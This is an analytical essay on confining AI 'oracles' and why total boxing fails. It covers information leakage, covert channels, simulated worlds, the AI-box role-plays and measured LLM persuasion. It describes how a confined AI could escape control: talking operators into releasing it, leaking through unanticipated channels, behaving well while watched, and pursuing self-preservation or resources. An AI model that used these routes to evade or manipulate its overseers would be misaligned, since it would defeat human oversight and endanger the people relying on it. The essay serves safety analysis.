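# Information leakage from confined AI oracles, and why total boxing is useless

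## Oracles, boxes and the confinement problem

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence that is permitted to affect the world only through its answers to questions. People decide what to do with those answers. A machine far more intelligent than any person might find cures for diseases, but it might also pursue aims that nobody intended it to have. If it can only answer questions, its operators seem to get the benefit of its intelligence without giving up control. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, and Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, examined whether anyone could confine such a system safely. They met the difficulty that an oracle is useful only if its answers change what its operators do, which already gives it influence over the world.

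Bostrom, a philosopher, had earlier proposed the general idea under the name Oracle AI. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), a survey by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, describes oracles ranging from a system that takes any question to a specialist that replies only "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single topic. Yampolskiy also reported the hope that an oracle could help people work out how to build a safe AI that has no such limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that he would choose an oracle if he knew superintelligence was only a decade away, because a simpler system would be more likely to stay under control.

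A system's box is the set of physical and software barriers that keep it from acting on the outside world or communicating with it, and boxing is the practice of building those barriers. Total boxing is confinement so complete that no information from the system reaches anyone outside. Boxing is a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do without changing its aims. Motivation selection, which Armstrong and colleagues call motivational control, instead shapes the aims so that the system does not seek harmful outcomes. A common view is that boxing can at best supplement motivation selection, since a more capable system is more likely to get past any given barrier. But boxing has the advantage that builders can specify a box without first working out what aims a machine should have.

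Many restrictions on oracles limit how much information the system may give people, which can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A channel that carries n bits can distinguish 2 to the power n messages, so 10 bits distinguish 1,024 messages and 20 bits distinguish a little over a million. The specialist that can also reply "unknown" has three possible answers, so each reply carries at most about 1.58 bits. The total grows with use, and twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a list of a million just as well as a single longer answer can. Bits do not measure importance, since a one-bit answer can settle whether a surgeon should operate.

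### Lampson's service program

The problem of keeping information inside a program is much older than the worry about superintelligence. Lampson (1973) described it in a three-page paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, and his concern was commercial privacy. A customer wants to use a program (the service) that belongs to someone else (the owner). For example, the service might calculate the tax due from a year of the customer's accounts. The customer cannot inspect the code because the owner regards it as a trade secret.

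Ordinary access controls can stop the service from reading files the customer has not offered, but they don't protect the data the customer did offer. The service can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad work produces wrong results that the customer can complain about, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can pass information only to its caller.

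Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program without first proving anything about its code. He did not claim that every program would still work when confined, and he accepted that a program that tried to leak information might get stuck.

Lampson's most instructive example is the bill. The service's owner must receive one to get paid, and if the service computes the charge, the charge can depend on the customer's data. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. A bill with a thousand possible values can carry just under 10 bits.

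He sorted such routes into three classes. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outside program can read, at once or later, such as a file that the operating system maintains. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information out of the service, but they may also carry information they shouldn't. Covert channels are effects that nobody designed to carry information; his example is the load that a running program places on a shared computer. When the confined program is an oracle, the channel through which it is meant to answer is usually called the authorised channel, and leakage is any information that leaves without authorisation, by any route.

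To close every leak, a confined program must first be memoryless. Otherwise it could store one customer's data and hand it over the next time its owner called the program. If the program is memoryless, it is then enough that it makes no calls on any other program, a rule Lampson named total isolation. He admitted that this rule is quite impractical. Programs depend on the supervisor (the core of the operating system) for input, output and processor time, and even innocuous-looking requests to the supervisor can leak information.

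Lampson's second rule, transitivity, is looser. A confined program may call another program if the customer either trusts that program or confines it too. The supervisor cannot run under confinement, so the customer has to trust it, and whoever writes it must find and block every channel. For storage, Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would do once the supervisor's author had identified all of it. For the other two classes, legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the caller rather than the service determines everything that goes into them. Customers would therefore write their own bills, and Lampson pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes terms, the buyer computes the price from them and sends an order, and the vendor can refuse it.

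Masking a covert channel also requires enforcement. The customer may specify how much load the program should appear to place on the machine, but the supervisor has to produce that appearance. It may have to slow the program down or generate pointless activity to hide the real pattern. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward but thought it might take a lot of computing resources. For example, if running time is to reveal nothing about the data, every job has to take as long as the slowest.

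Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the most information they can carry in a given time. Noise slows a leak but does not remove the need for a limit. As Lampson noted, information theory allows reliable transmission over a noisy channel however faint the signal, provided that it is not zero. Without full enforcement, the customer therefore has to decide what rate of leakage is acceptable.

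Limiting a channel's capacity is a good defence only where harm grows with the volume of what escapes, because a very short damaging message can still get through. A channel limited to one hundredth of a bit per second carries 36 bits an hour, or 864 a day. At that rate, a ten-kilobyte set of accounts (80,000 bits) would take about three months to leak, so a customer who uses the service for an hour has little to fear. A four-digit code is only about 13 bits and could leak in 22 minutes.

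Both remedies also leave a gap, because a supervisor can block or slow only the channels its author has listed. Lampson conceded that no rigorous method was likely to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of a plausibility argument, he assumed that his own few examples were a sufficient list.

### From programs to artificial minds

Yampolskiy's survey traces the idea of confining a very capable AI to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. According to the survey, Drexler suggested confining transhuman machines so that people could study their outputs and use them safely. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes a container in detail, but for molecular machines rather than AI. His thumb-sized "sealed assembler laboratory" holds these machines, some of which can copy themselves. Nested shells and layers of sensors surround the work space, and any attempt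 to pierce them sets off a charge that destroys everything inside. Fine wires carry signals through the shells, so only information can leave. After a public review of a design's safety, people could have it built outside the laboratory.

This arrangement is sensible for self-copying machines, where the danger lies in the object, but it is the reverse of what Lampson's service needs, which is to keep information in. An AI system raises both worries. Drexler recognized the second in an endnote to *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would also be able to scheme, perhaps to persuade people to give it more information and ability. Much later, Drexler (2015) returned to the subject in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, looking for strategies that would give people safe access to superintelligent problem-solving.

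The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the word "leakproof" in an October 2009 talk about the singularity, the runaway improvement that some expect once machines can design better machines. A contemporary account of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give no external input, and go slow. He developed the idea in a 2010 essay. According to Yampolskiy, Chalmers thought it safer to create AI in a simulated world than in a robot body, even if the method was not foolproof, but granted that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible or pointless.

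The rule against external input is new. Lampson's customer restricts what the service can read because the customer's files are private. Chalmers restricted input because a system that knows enough about human psychology could work out how to get people to release it. On his view, a safe container has to keep information from leaking in as well as out.

Yampolskiy then combined the computer-security problem with the philosophical one. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI system to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. Under this definition, a system that breaks the restriction has escaped.

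The definition is broader than the everyday picture of escape, in which a program copies itself to another machine. A single unauthorised message counts as an escape, even if the system never leaves its computer. The definition also covers Chalmers's worry about input, because "exchange" includes traffic in both directions. But it excludes any answer the authority has approved, whatever the consequences.

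Yampolskiy then proposed a confinement protocol, hoping only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the system. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and discusses gaining researchers a little more time. It also slightly changes the idea of a covert channel, adding that the designers of the confinement did not anticipate the channel, as well as that it was not intended to carry information.

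That addition matters more for an AI than it would have for a tax program. In Lampson's example, the program's owner has to think of a leak in advance and write it into the code. A superintelligent system could look for leaks itself while it runs, even if its owner had no bad intentions, and might well find some that its designers had missed. Lampson could set aside the incompleteness of his list and continue his argument, but it becomes a central weakness when the confined program is a superintelligent AI.

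*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible even in principle. The paper assumes that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, with input potentially as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which nobody can do. This argument applies to a supervisor who must predict what the system will do. It has much less force against Lampson's approach, in which the supervisor predicts nothing and blocks the same channels for every program, harmless or not. Such crude restriction avoids the theorem but makes the system less useful.

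### The machine that the oracle paper assumes

Armstrong and colleagues analyse an oracle that runs on one physical substrate, such as a single computer, so its operators can put barriers around it and switch it off. The operators can also reset it to an earlier state. The oracle can read its store of background knowledge but cannot alter it.

These assumptions provide some of the protection of Lampson's conditions. A reset makes the oracle memoryless, since nothing it worked out during one session survives into the next. The read-only store closes a storage channel, because the system cannot write information there for a later version of itself. Both protections depend on what the operators do. If they copy an earlier answer into a new question, they carry information across the reset. Forbidding this would make the oracle tedious to use on any long problem, because it could never build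 on its earlier answers.

The store of knowledge also departs from Chalmers, whose simulated beings were to learn as little as possible about the people who built their world. An oracle that knew nothing about its builders' world could hardly answer questions about their medicine or economies, so this design gives up much of the protection that ignorance would provide.

An oracle must be able to answer its operators, and Lampson's conditions do not restrict that channel. He defined confinement as passing information to nobody but the caller, and he could exempt the caller because his customer was entitled to the result and in no danger from it. An oracle's operators are its callers, so confinement does not protect them from its answers. They also cannot protect themselves by masking, as his customer did with the bill, because masking requires the caller to determine the output beforehand,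 and operators who could do that would have no reason to ask the question.

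## Why a sealed oracle is useless and an answering one has influence

Chalmers gave a short version of the argument in his 2010 essay to explain why a perfectly leakproof simulated world would be pointless even if someone could build it. An AI system can be useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, so they must at least be able to observe it. Observing the simulated world lets information out that affects the observers, so the world could be completely sealed only if nobody ever observed it.

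Merely watching a confined system can lead to its release because, as Chalmers pointed out, people control the exit. Whoever builds the simulation will presumably keep some means of giving the systems inside more access to the real world, such as an internet connection or a robot body, because many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on that access. The systems could therefore get out without breaking out, by doing something that leads the people watching to release them. A system that could talk might describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while its operators hesitate. Chalmers thought that getting released this way would be straightforward for a system far beyond human intelligence, but he based this on the gap in intelligence, not on evidence about how far people can be persuaded.

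The systems wouldn't even need to talk to their observers. A system that had read human texts could model its observers and behave, inside its simulated world, in whatever way would get them to open that world. This is why Chalmers wanted to keep information from leaking in. Some would leak in anyway, because people design the simulated world and its inhabitants could draw conclusions from the design. He advised builders to minimise quirks and any hint of a designer, but he thought a superintelligence might still find hints they had missed. It might even plan an escape just because designers might exist.

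According to *the leakproof singularity*, the account of his 2009 talk, people must be able to see into the simulation, but the minds inside must not be able to tell how people react. The minds can still influence the observers, who may change their plans because of what they see. But the minds can't find out which of their acts had which effect, so they can't improve their influence by trial and error. An oracle's operators lose this protection whenever they ask a follow-up question, because the question reveals how they reacted to the last answer.

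### A model of influence

The argument does not depend on simulations. Suppose an oracle can give any answer y from some set, and the operators respond to y with the action r(y). The rule r describes what the operators would really do, which may differ from what they have promised. If r(y) is the same for every y, they would have acted the same way without the oracle, so it is worthless as a guide to action. If r(y) differs between at least two answers, whoever picks the answer also picks between those actions, so a useful oracle has influence.

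Suppose a hospital facing an outbreak has two existing drugs, A and B. One would save 100 lives and the other would save 20, but the doctors don't know which is which. If they guess, they save 60 lives on average. An honest oracle that knows the answer raises this to 100, so its advice saves 40 more lives on average. A hostile oracle names the worse drug, and the hospital saves only 20. Now suppose the hospital will also manufacture any new drug the oracle designs, without testing it. An honest design would save 150 lives, and a hostile one would kill 10,000 people.

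| What the hospital does | Lives saved, honest oracle | Lives saved, hostile oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the answer | 60 on average | 60 on average |
| Gives whichever existing drug the oracle names | 100 | 20 |
| Also makes any drug the oracle designs | 150 | −10,000 |

An oracle can't make the result worse than the worst action the rule allows, whatever its aims and however cleverly it chooses its answer. If u(a) is the value of action a, and r(y) is the action the rule selects after answer y, then u(r(y)) is at least the smallest u(a) among the actions the rule can select. The operators can work out this minimum without understanding the oracle, as long as they understand their own options.

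With the two existing drugs, the worst outcome is 20 lives saved, 40 fewer than guessing would save on average. If p is the probability that the oracle is honest, following its advice saves 20 + 80p lives on average, which beats guessing when p is above one half. Compared with letting the oracle choose between A and B, making the untested design gains 50 lives if the oracle is honest and loses 10,020 if it is hostile. The hospital would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the oracle is honest for the design to be worth making.

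The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't apply to the floor, just as it doesn't apply to Lampson's blocked channels, because nobody has to predict what the oracle will do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, illustrates the theorem with a short program. The program runs a second program and then carries out a harmful function, so the harm happens if and only if the second program halts (finishes instead of running forever). No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can tell whether this harm will happen. But if the hospital will only ever give drug A or drug B, the patients get one of the two whatever the oracle computes.

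This guarantee holds only if the description of the rule includes everything that follows from an answer. If a doctor reads the oracle's explanation and then publishes it, or changes her mind about connecting the oracle to the internet, the description has to include those actions too. In the extreme case, Chalmers's exit, some answer would get the operators to open the box. The reachable actions would then include everything an unconfined system could do, which lowers the floor. Leaks through covert channels bypass the rule, so the operators have to solve Lampson's problem separately.

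### What the remedies change

Proposals for safer oracles change different parts of this model. Allowing fewer answers limits the number of reachable actions, since two answers can lead to at most two actions, but it doesn't make any of those actions less harmful. If the hospital has a dangerous drug ready to ship and is waiting for a yes or no, a one-bit answer can cause a disaster.

Operators can instead limit themselves to a list of actions drawn up in advance, including only those they could accept if an enemy chose among them. This makes the worst possible outcome less bad, and it works even if the oracle's answers are long, provided that reading them doesn't tempt anyone to go beyond the list. The hospital would refuse to make new designs, and it would forgo the 50 extra lives that a design from an honest oracle would have saved. In general, this remedy rules out solutions that nobody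 had thought of, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligent oracle.

A designer might also try to remove the oracle's motive to steer. This leaves the answers and actions unchanged and raises p, the chance that an answer is honest. If it works, the oracle remains just as useful. But the floor doesn't change, so the operators are relying on their estimate of p. For the untested drug, being 99% sure that the answer is honest would not be enough.

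The remaining remedy is to filter the oracle's answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose the hospital tests each new design, the tests catch 99% of harmful designs and pass all honest ones, and the doctors guess between A and B when a design fails. The expected loss with a hostile oracle then falls from 10,000 lives to about 41, and the hospital needs to be only 55% sure that the oracle is honest to prefer this policy to the choice between A and B. However, the worst reachable outcome is still 10,000 deaths. The 99% figure also has to hold for designs that a hostile superintelligence has selected to pass, and a test that catches 99% of honest mistakes might catch far fewer of those.

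### Cages and simulated worlds

Armstrong and colleagues reached the same point by considering physical security, which they regarded as the easy part of the problem because people know how to keep a machine in a room. But an oracle can have influence without leaving the room, because its operators act on its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warns of traps, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or help) and simple dependence on the oracle. Dependence can develop without any hostile intention. As people consult the oracle about more of their decisions, its answers can affect more actions, even if nobody ever decides to extend its influence.

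A virtual world may seem to confine an AI more securely than a locked room. As Chalmers imagined it, a system would have free rein inside the simulation but no way to act directly on the outside, and people could study it in many environments before deciding whether to give it more access. He considered two ways to build such a world. One is to simulate something like an entire physical world, brains included, which would take enormous computing power. The other is to simulate a simple physics and run the minds as separate processes, as existing virtual worlds do. The inhabitants would then never find brains inside their heads, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and body are different substances. They would also find it harder to examine and improve their own workings. He thought slower self-improvement might not be bad, because it would give people time to observe the systems.

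If the systems turned out badly, the operators could leave them in isolation or slow the simulation's clock. Chalmers was reluctant to switch the simulation off, which he considered a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. If the systems seemed benign, the operators could allow limited communication at first, and later give them physical bodies and access to their own code. All of these decisions depend on what the operators have observed, so a virtual world also has a response rule, and release is one of the possible responses. A system that suspected it was being watched could behave well until the barriers came down, so the test is informative only if the system doesn't know about it.

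Armstrong and colleagues noted that the virtual world stops working as a safeguard once the oracle has to know about people. An oracle in a world without humans could still prove theorems, since mathematics would be the same there, and it could study our physics if the simulation copied it faithfully. But questions about medicine or economies require knowledge of people, and even the wording of a question reveals something about whoever asked it. So the proposal might suit an oracle for pure mathematics, but it fails for most of what people would want to ask.

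Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries on his essay, said that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. He expected superintelligent beings to run millions of simulated universes unobserved and collect statistics at the end, with little danger to themselves. But the statistics are still an answer if they change what anyone does. Averaging weakens each run's influence. If scientists average a number between 0 and 1 over a million runs, a single deceptive run can shift the result by at most one millionth. But if every run contains the same kind of mind and these minds all reason alike, they could shift it together.

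### From influence to danger

Influence alone isn't dangerous. A tide table influences when ships sail, but it has no intentions. An oracle can steer people into harm only if it has preferences about what happens after it answers, at least one possible answer would lead to a harmful action, and it knows enough about its operators to tell which answer that is.

An oracle might not have such preferences. Chalmers considered a system that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thought it might pose fewer risks than an autonomous one, at least in responsible hands, and could be a useful first step. But he set the idea aside, partly because people might not be able to build very capable systems that way and partly because someone would probably build autonomous ones eventually. His working assumption from then on was that AI systems have goals, so he explicitly claimed only that a superintelligence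 will get out if it wants to.

Even a goal that sounds harmless might give an oracle preferences about the world. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue similar intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. An oracle whose only goal was to answer as many questions correctly as possible could then favour answers that led its operators to keep it running or buy it more computers. It would have reason to do this only if it planned around the consequences of its answers. A system that valued only the correctness of its current answer would not. We can't tell from the general argument about oracles which kind of system a builder would end up with.

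The preferences might also be good. Chalmers noted that if Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral, a superintelligence might be benign because of its intelligence. He leaned towards Hume's view that a system can value anything, however rational it is. Haider describes a similar dispute between Mark Waser and Armstrong. Waser argues that even rudimentary ethics would develop towards fairness and non-harm because these help agents cooperate. Armstrong replies that a system pursuing a particular goal may have no motive to heed moral facts. Waser's argument is only partly reassuring about an oracle, because an oracle needs its operators' cooperation most while they still control it.

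An oracle with no preferences about outcomes can still do harm by being wrong. The hospital that makes an untested design may kill its patients whether the flaw is malicious or an honest error. A hostile oracle would look for the most harmful answer, though, while a mistake might fall anywhere among the possible answers. An oracle that was indifferent to what people did with its answers would also have no reason of its own to warn them about a dangerous one. Haider discusses a similar case, a proposal that Soares and colleagues examined to make an AI system indifferent to whether people shut it down. The system would not resist the off switch, but it would not make even a small effort to keep the switch working either.

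### The verdicts of the two 2012 papers

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that operators should box an oracle but that boxing is not enough. They wrote that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", though not particularly safe.

The response-rule model supports this stronger claim up to a point. An unrestricted system with the same aims could give any answer the oracle could, with the same effects, and it would also have other options. But this assumes that people would respond to both systems in the same way. If they trusted the oracle more because it was in a box, or built a more powerful one because it seemed safe, its answers could lead to worse actions than those of a weaker system that everyone distrusted. The more cautious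 claim that an oracle "might be safer" is easier to defend.

Bostrom returned to the dilemma in 2014, warning, as Haider reports, that complete isolation could sacrifice an AI's benefits, while even minimal channels could let it escape or manipulate its surroundings. Haider concludes that seeking a perfect balance between security and usefulness is futile and recommends accepting a small but non-zero error rate. The advice is sensible, but the impossibility claim behind it depends on a demanding definition of control, which requires people to be able to predict everything the system does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. The hospital that gives only drug A or B has much less control than that, but it still has a guaranteed limit on how bad the outcome can be.

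Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last but thought the delay would be worthwhile. Its value depends on how soon confinement fails and on what people do in the meantime. A box with a 10% chance of failing each year would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. Researchers who could finish their work in five years would have good reason to want such a box, even though it would probably fail within twenty.

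According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy also held that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers praised the analysis but was not sure he agreed with this rule. He thought it was probably inevitable that someone would produce an unconfined system with greater than human intelligence, and that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign. If he is right, the time gained by confinement can run out even if the box never fails, because someone else may build an unconfined system.

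## How far answers alone can move people

The hospital's guarantee holds only while the doctors keep to drugs A and B, and an oracle might talk them out of doing so. Armstrong and colleagues thought this kind of social engineering was an oracle's fastest route to power, and they advised operators to forbid long, undirected conversations. Their argument assumes that text on a screen can get people to act against their own interests or break rules they meant to keep, and the best-known evidence for this at the time came from a game.

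### The AI-box role-plays

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used a game to test whether a confined AI could talk its way out. One player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper who can release it, and they communicate only by text. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in 2002. If he failed to talk his way out, he would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first game, against Nathan Russell, and $20 in the second, against David McFadzean. The players agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later games.

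*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The AI wins if the gatekeeper types an agreed release phrase, and the gatekeeper wins by going two hours without typing it. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the phrase doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real bribes or threaten real harm, but can make threats within the story. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours.

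*AI-Box Experiment*, a third-party account, lists five games, three of them won by the AI side. The players never disclosed how the AI side won. Tuxedage, who has played both roles, later reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He then wrote his own version of the rules because he found Yudkowsky's lacking. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, another player described losing as the AI to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

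These results are weak evidence about real operators. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because everyone involved volunteered and people with a surprising result have more reason to write about it. The transcripts are secret, so nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside the game. *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* suggests that the AI player may have asked the gatekeeper to consider how the public would react to the result. A gatekeeper who wanted people to take dangerous AI seriously might then lose on purpose, but that argument wouldn't help a real AI in a box.

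The rules also take away an operator's simplest defences. One reader of the losing player's report said that if a real AI made a plausible case for release, he would think about it overnight and ask other people, which the game forbids. The gatekeeper had only $10 or $20 to lose by giving in, and nobody would come to harm. On the other hand, the AI player was only human and couldn't use bribes or trickery, as a real oracle might. If the players reported honestly, the games refute the idea that no argument could get a gatekeeper to give in, but they can't show how often it would happen.

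### Measured persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start.

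The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. These results weaken the case for Chalmers's plan to keep a confined system ignorant of human psychology, because a system that can persuade people with facts about the subject may not need to know much about the people themselves. But the tailoring used only basic information, such as people's age, politics and stated reasons, and a superintelligent system might be far more persuasive with detailed knowledge of its operators.

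Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, with 29.7% of the models' factual claims inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, operators couldn't remove an oracle's influence by checking its facts, since it could still choose which true facts to mention.

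*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people, including debaters and canvassers. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Both groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

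| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that let them study the AI | 9.7 |
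| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average, and the best reached 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that persuasion grows without limit as the persuader becomes more able. Before coaching, the elite debaters beat random members of the public by only 3.6 points. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models would gain about 3.2 points. They also mentioned theories that human psychology puts a hard limit on persuasion. A superintelligence might still find an argument unlike anything in these conversations, and we can't learn from trends among existing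 models whether such an argument exists.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that models matched or beat people in some and lost to them in others. Differences in context explained much of the disagreement. The 2026 experiments are better evidence on leading models because they tested newer models against people with proven skill, but they cover only written conversations between strangers.

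### From opinions to actions

Survey participants can change their opinion without giving anything up, so results about behaviour matter more for judging an oracle's influence. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and others with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

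*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of actions with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations' effects on attitudes correlated with their effects on behaviour. A model could therefore change what its operators do while barely changing their opinions, or the reverse.

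Giving up part of a small bonus for a respected charity is also very different from releasing a confined system. Most people would approve of the donations, which broke no rule and endangered nobody, whereas an operator who opened a box would be breaking an explicit instruction and might expect terrible consequences. None of these experiments asked participants to do something they had promised not to do.

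The effects also faded. The researchers who tested the debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But an operator could open the box during the conversation, before the effect fades, and has to do so only once.

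### Conversations, single messages and short replies

People who advise forbidding long conversations assume that an oracle has less influence when its operators let it write less. The 2025 experiments tested this directly by having some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that a message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. With both models, a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

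*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that fixed messages persuaded people as well as live conversation did, so narrowing the exchange had even less benefit there. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are probably the better guide, because they were far larger and found the same advantage for conversation over fixed messages with each of two models. But neither result suggests that an oracle becomes harmless once its operators stop replying to it.

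The second of the 2026 experiments tested shorter, slower replies. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those models' replies averaged 55 words, and their effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. The number of rounds per conversation stayed the same.

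Under limits on length and speed, the models wrote 81% fewer words per reply and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, but they lost only about 30% of their persuasive effect. Operators who imposed the same limits on an oracle would still be reading answers as persuasive as a coached champion debater's. Since the researchers changed length and speed together, we can't tell which limit mattered more.

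A word limit might do even less against an oracle that adapts by putting more claims into each sentence. Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that message length no longer significantly explained the models' advantage once the analysis included other features of their language. These are correlations, though, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while holding length fixed.

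The argument against long exposure to an oracle is even weaker. In the same study of incentivized humans, the models became less persuasive over successive interactions, while the human persuaders held steady. Participants may have got used to the models' style. But the study measured a series of separate attempts within one experiment, so we can't infer from it what would happen if an operator worked with an oracle for months and came to rely on it.

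The other half of the 2012 advice, to avoid undirected conversations, remains untested. The researchers gave the models both a topic and a side to argue for, whereas an oracle in an open conversation could look for whichever subject made its operator most willing to bend the rules. Two hundred words of English also carry very roughly a thousand bits, so the experiments provide little evidence about the narrowest proposals, such as an oracle that can answer only yes or no.

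### Operators who expect manipulation

Participants in these experiments had no duty to resist persuasion, whereas an oracle's operators would know that it might be hostile. But knowing that a machine wrote a text seems to offer little protection. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, researchers showed people AI-written policy arguments labeled as the work of either an AI or a human. More than nine in ten people who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved readers 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did not significantly change that effect.

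A warning about the machine's motives may work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view of academic economists, and it was less persuasive when they had told participants that it was politically biased. An oracle's operators could receive a much stronger warning. But because ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus, the warning in this experiment made people less willing to accept good advice.

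People can also change their minds when they know that an AI is trying to persuade them. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, reported that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is much less than the shifts on policy issues in the UK, perhaps because people hold their views about candidates more firmly, and a trained operator might be even more firmly committed to keeping a box closed.

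Average shifts are a poor measure of the risk to a box, since one operator giving in once may be enough for a release. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be 63%. An experiment could find a tiny average effect and miss a risk of that size. To estimate the risk, researchers would need many trials with trained operators who had something serious to lose. The AI-box games are the closest anyone in this literature has come to such trials.

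The experiments may also understate an oracle's influence over ordinary decisions. Participants in the political studies already had an opinion, and the AI had to argue them out of it. A doctor who asks an oracle to design a drug has no design of her own to defend. She asks because she expects the oracle to do better than she would, so she may follow a harmful answer without needing to be persuaded.

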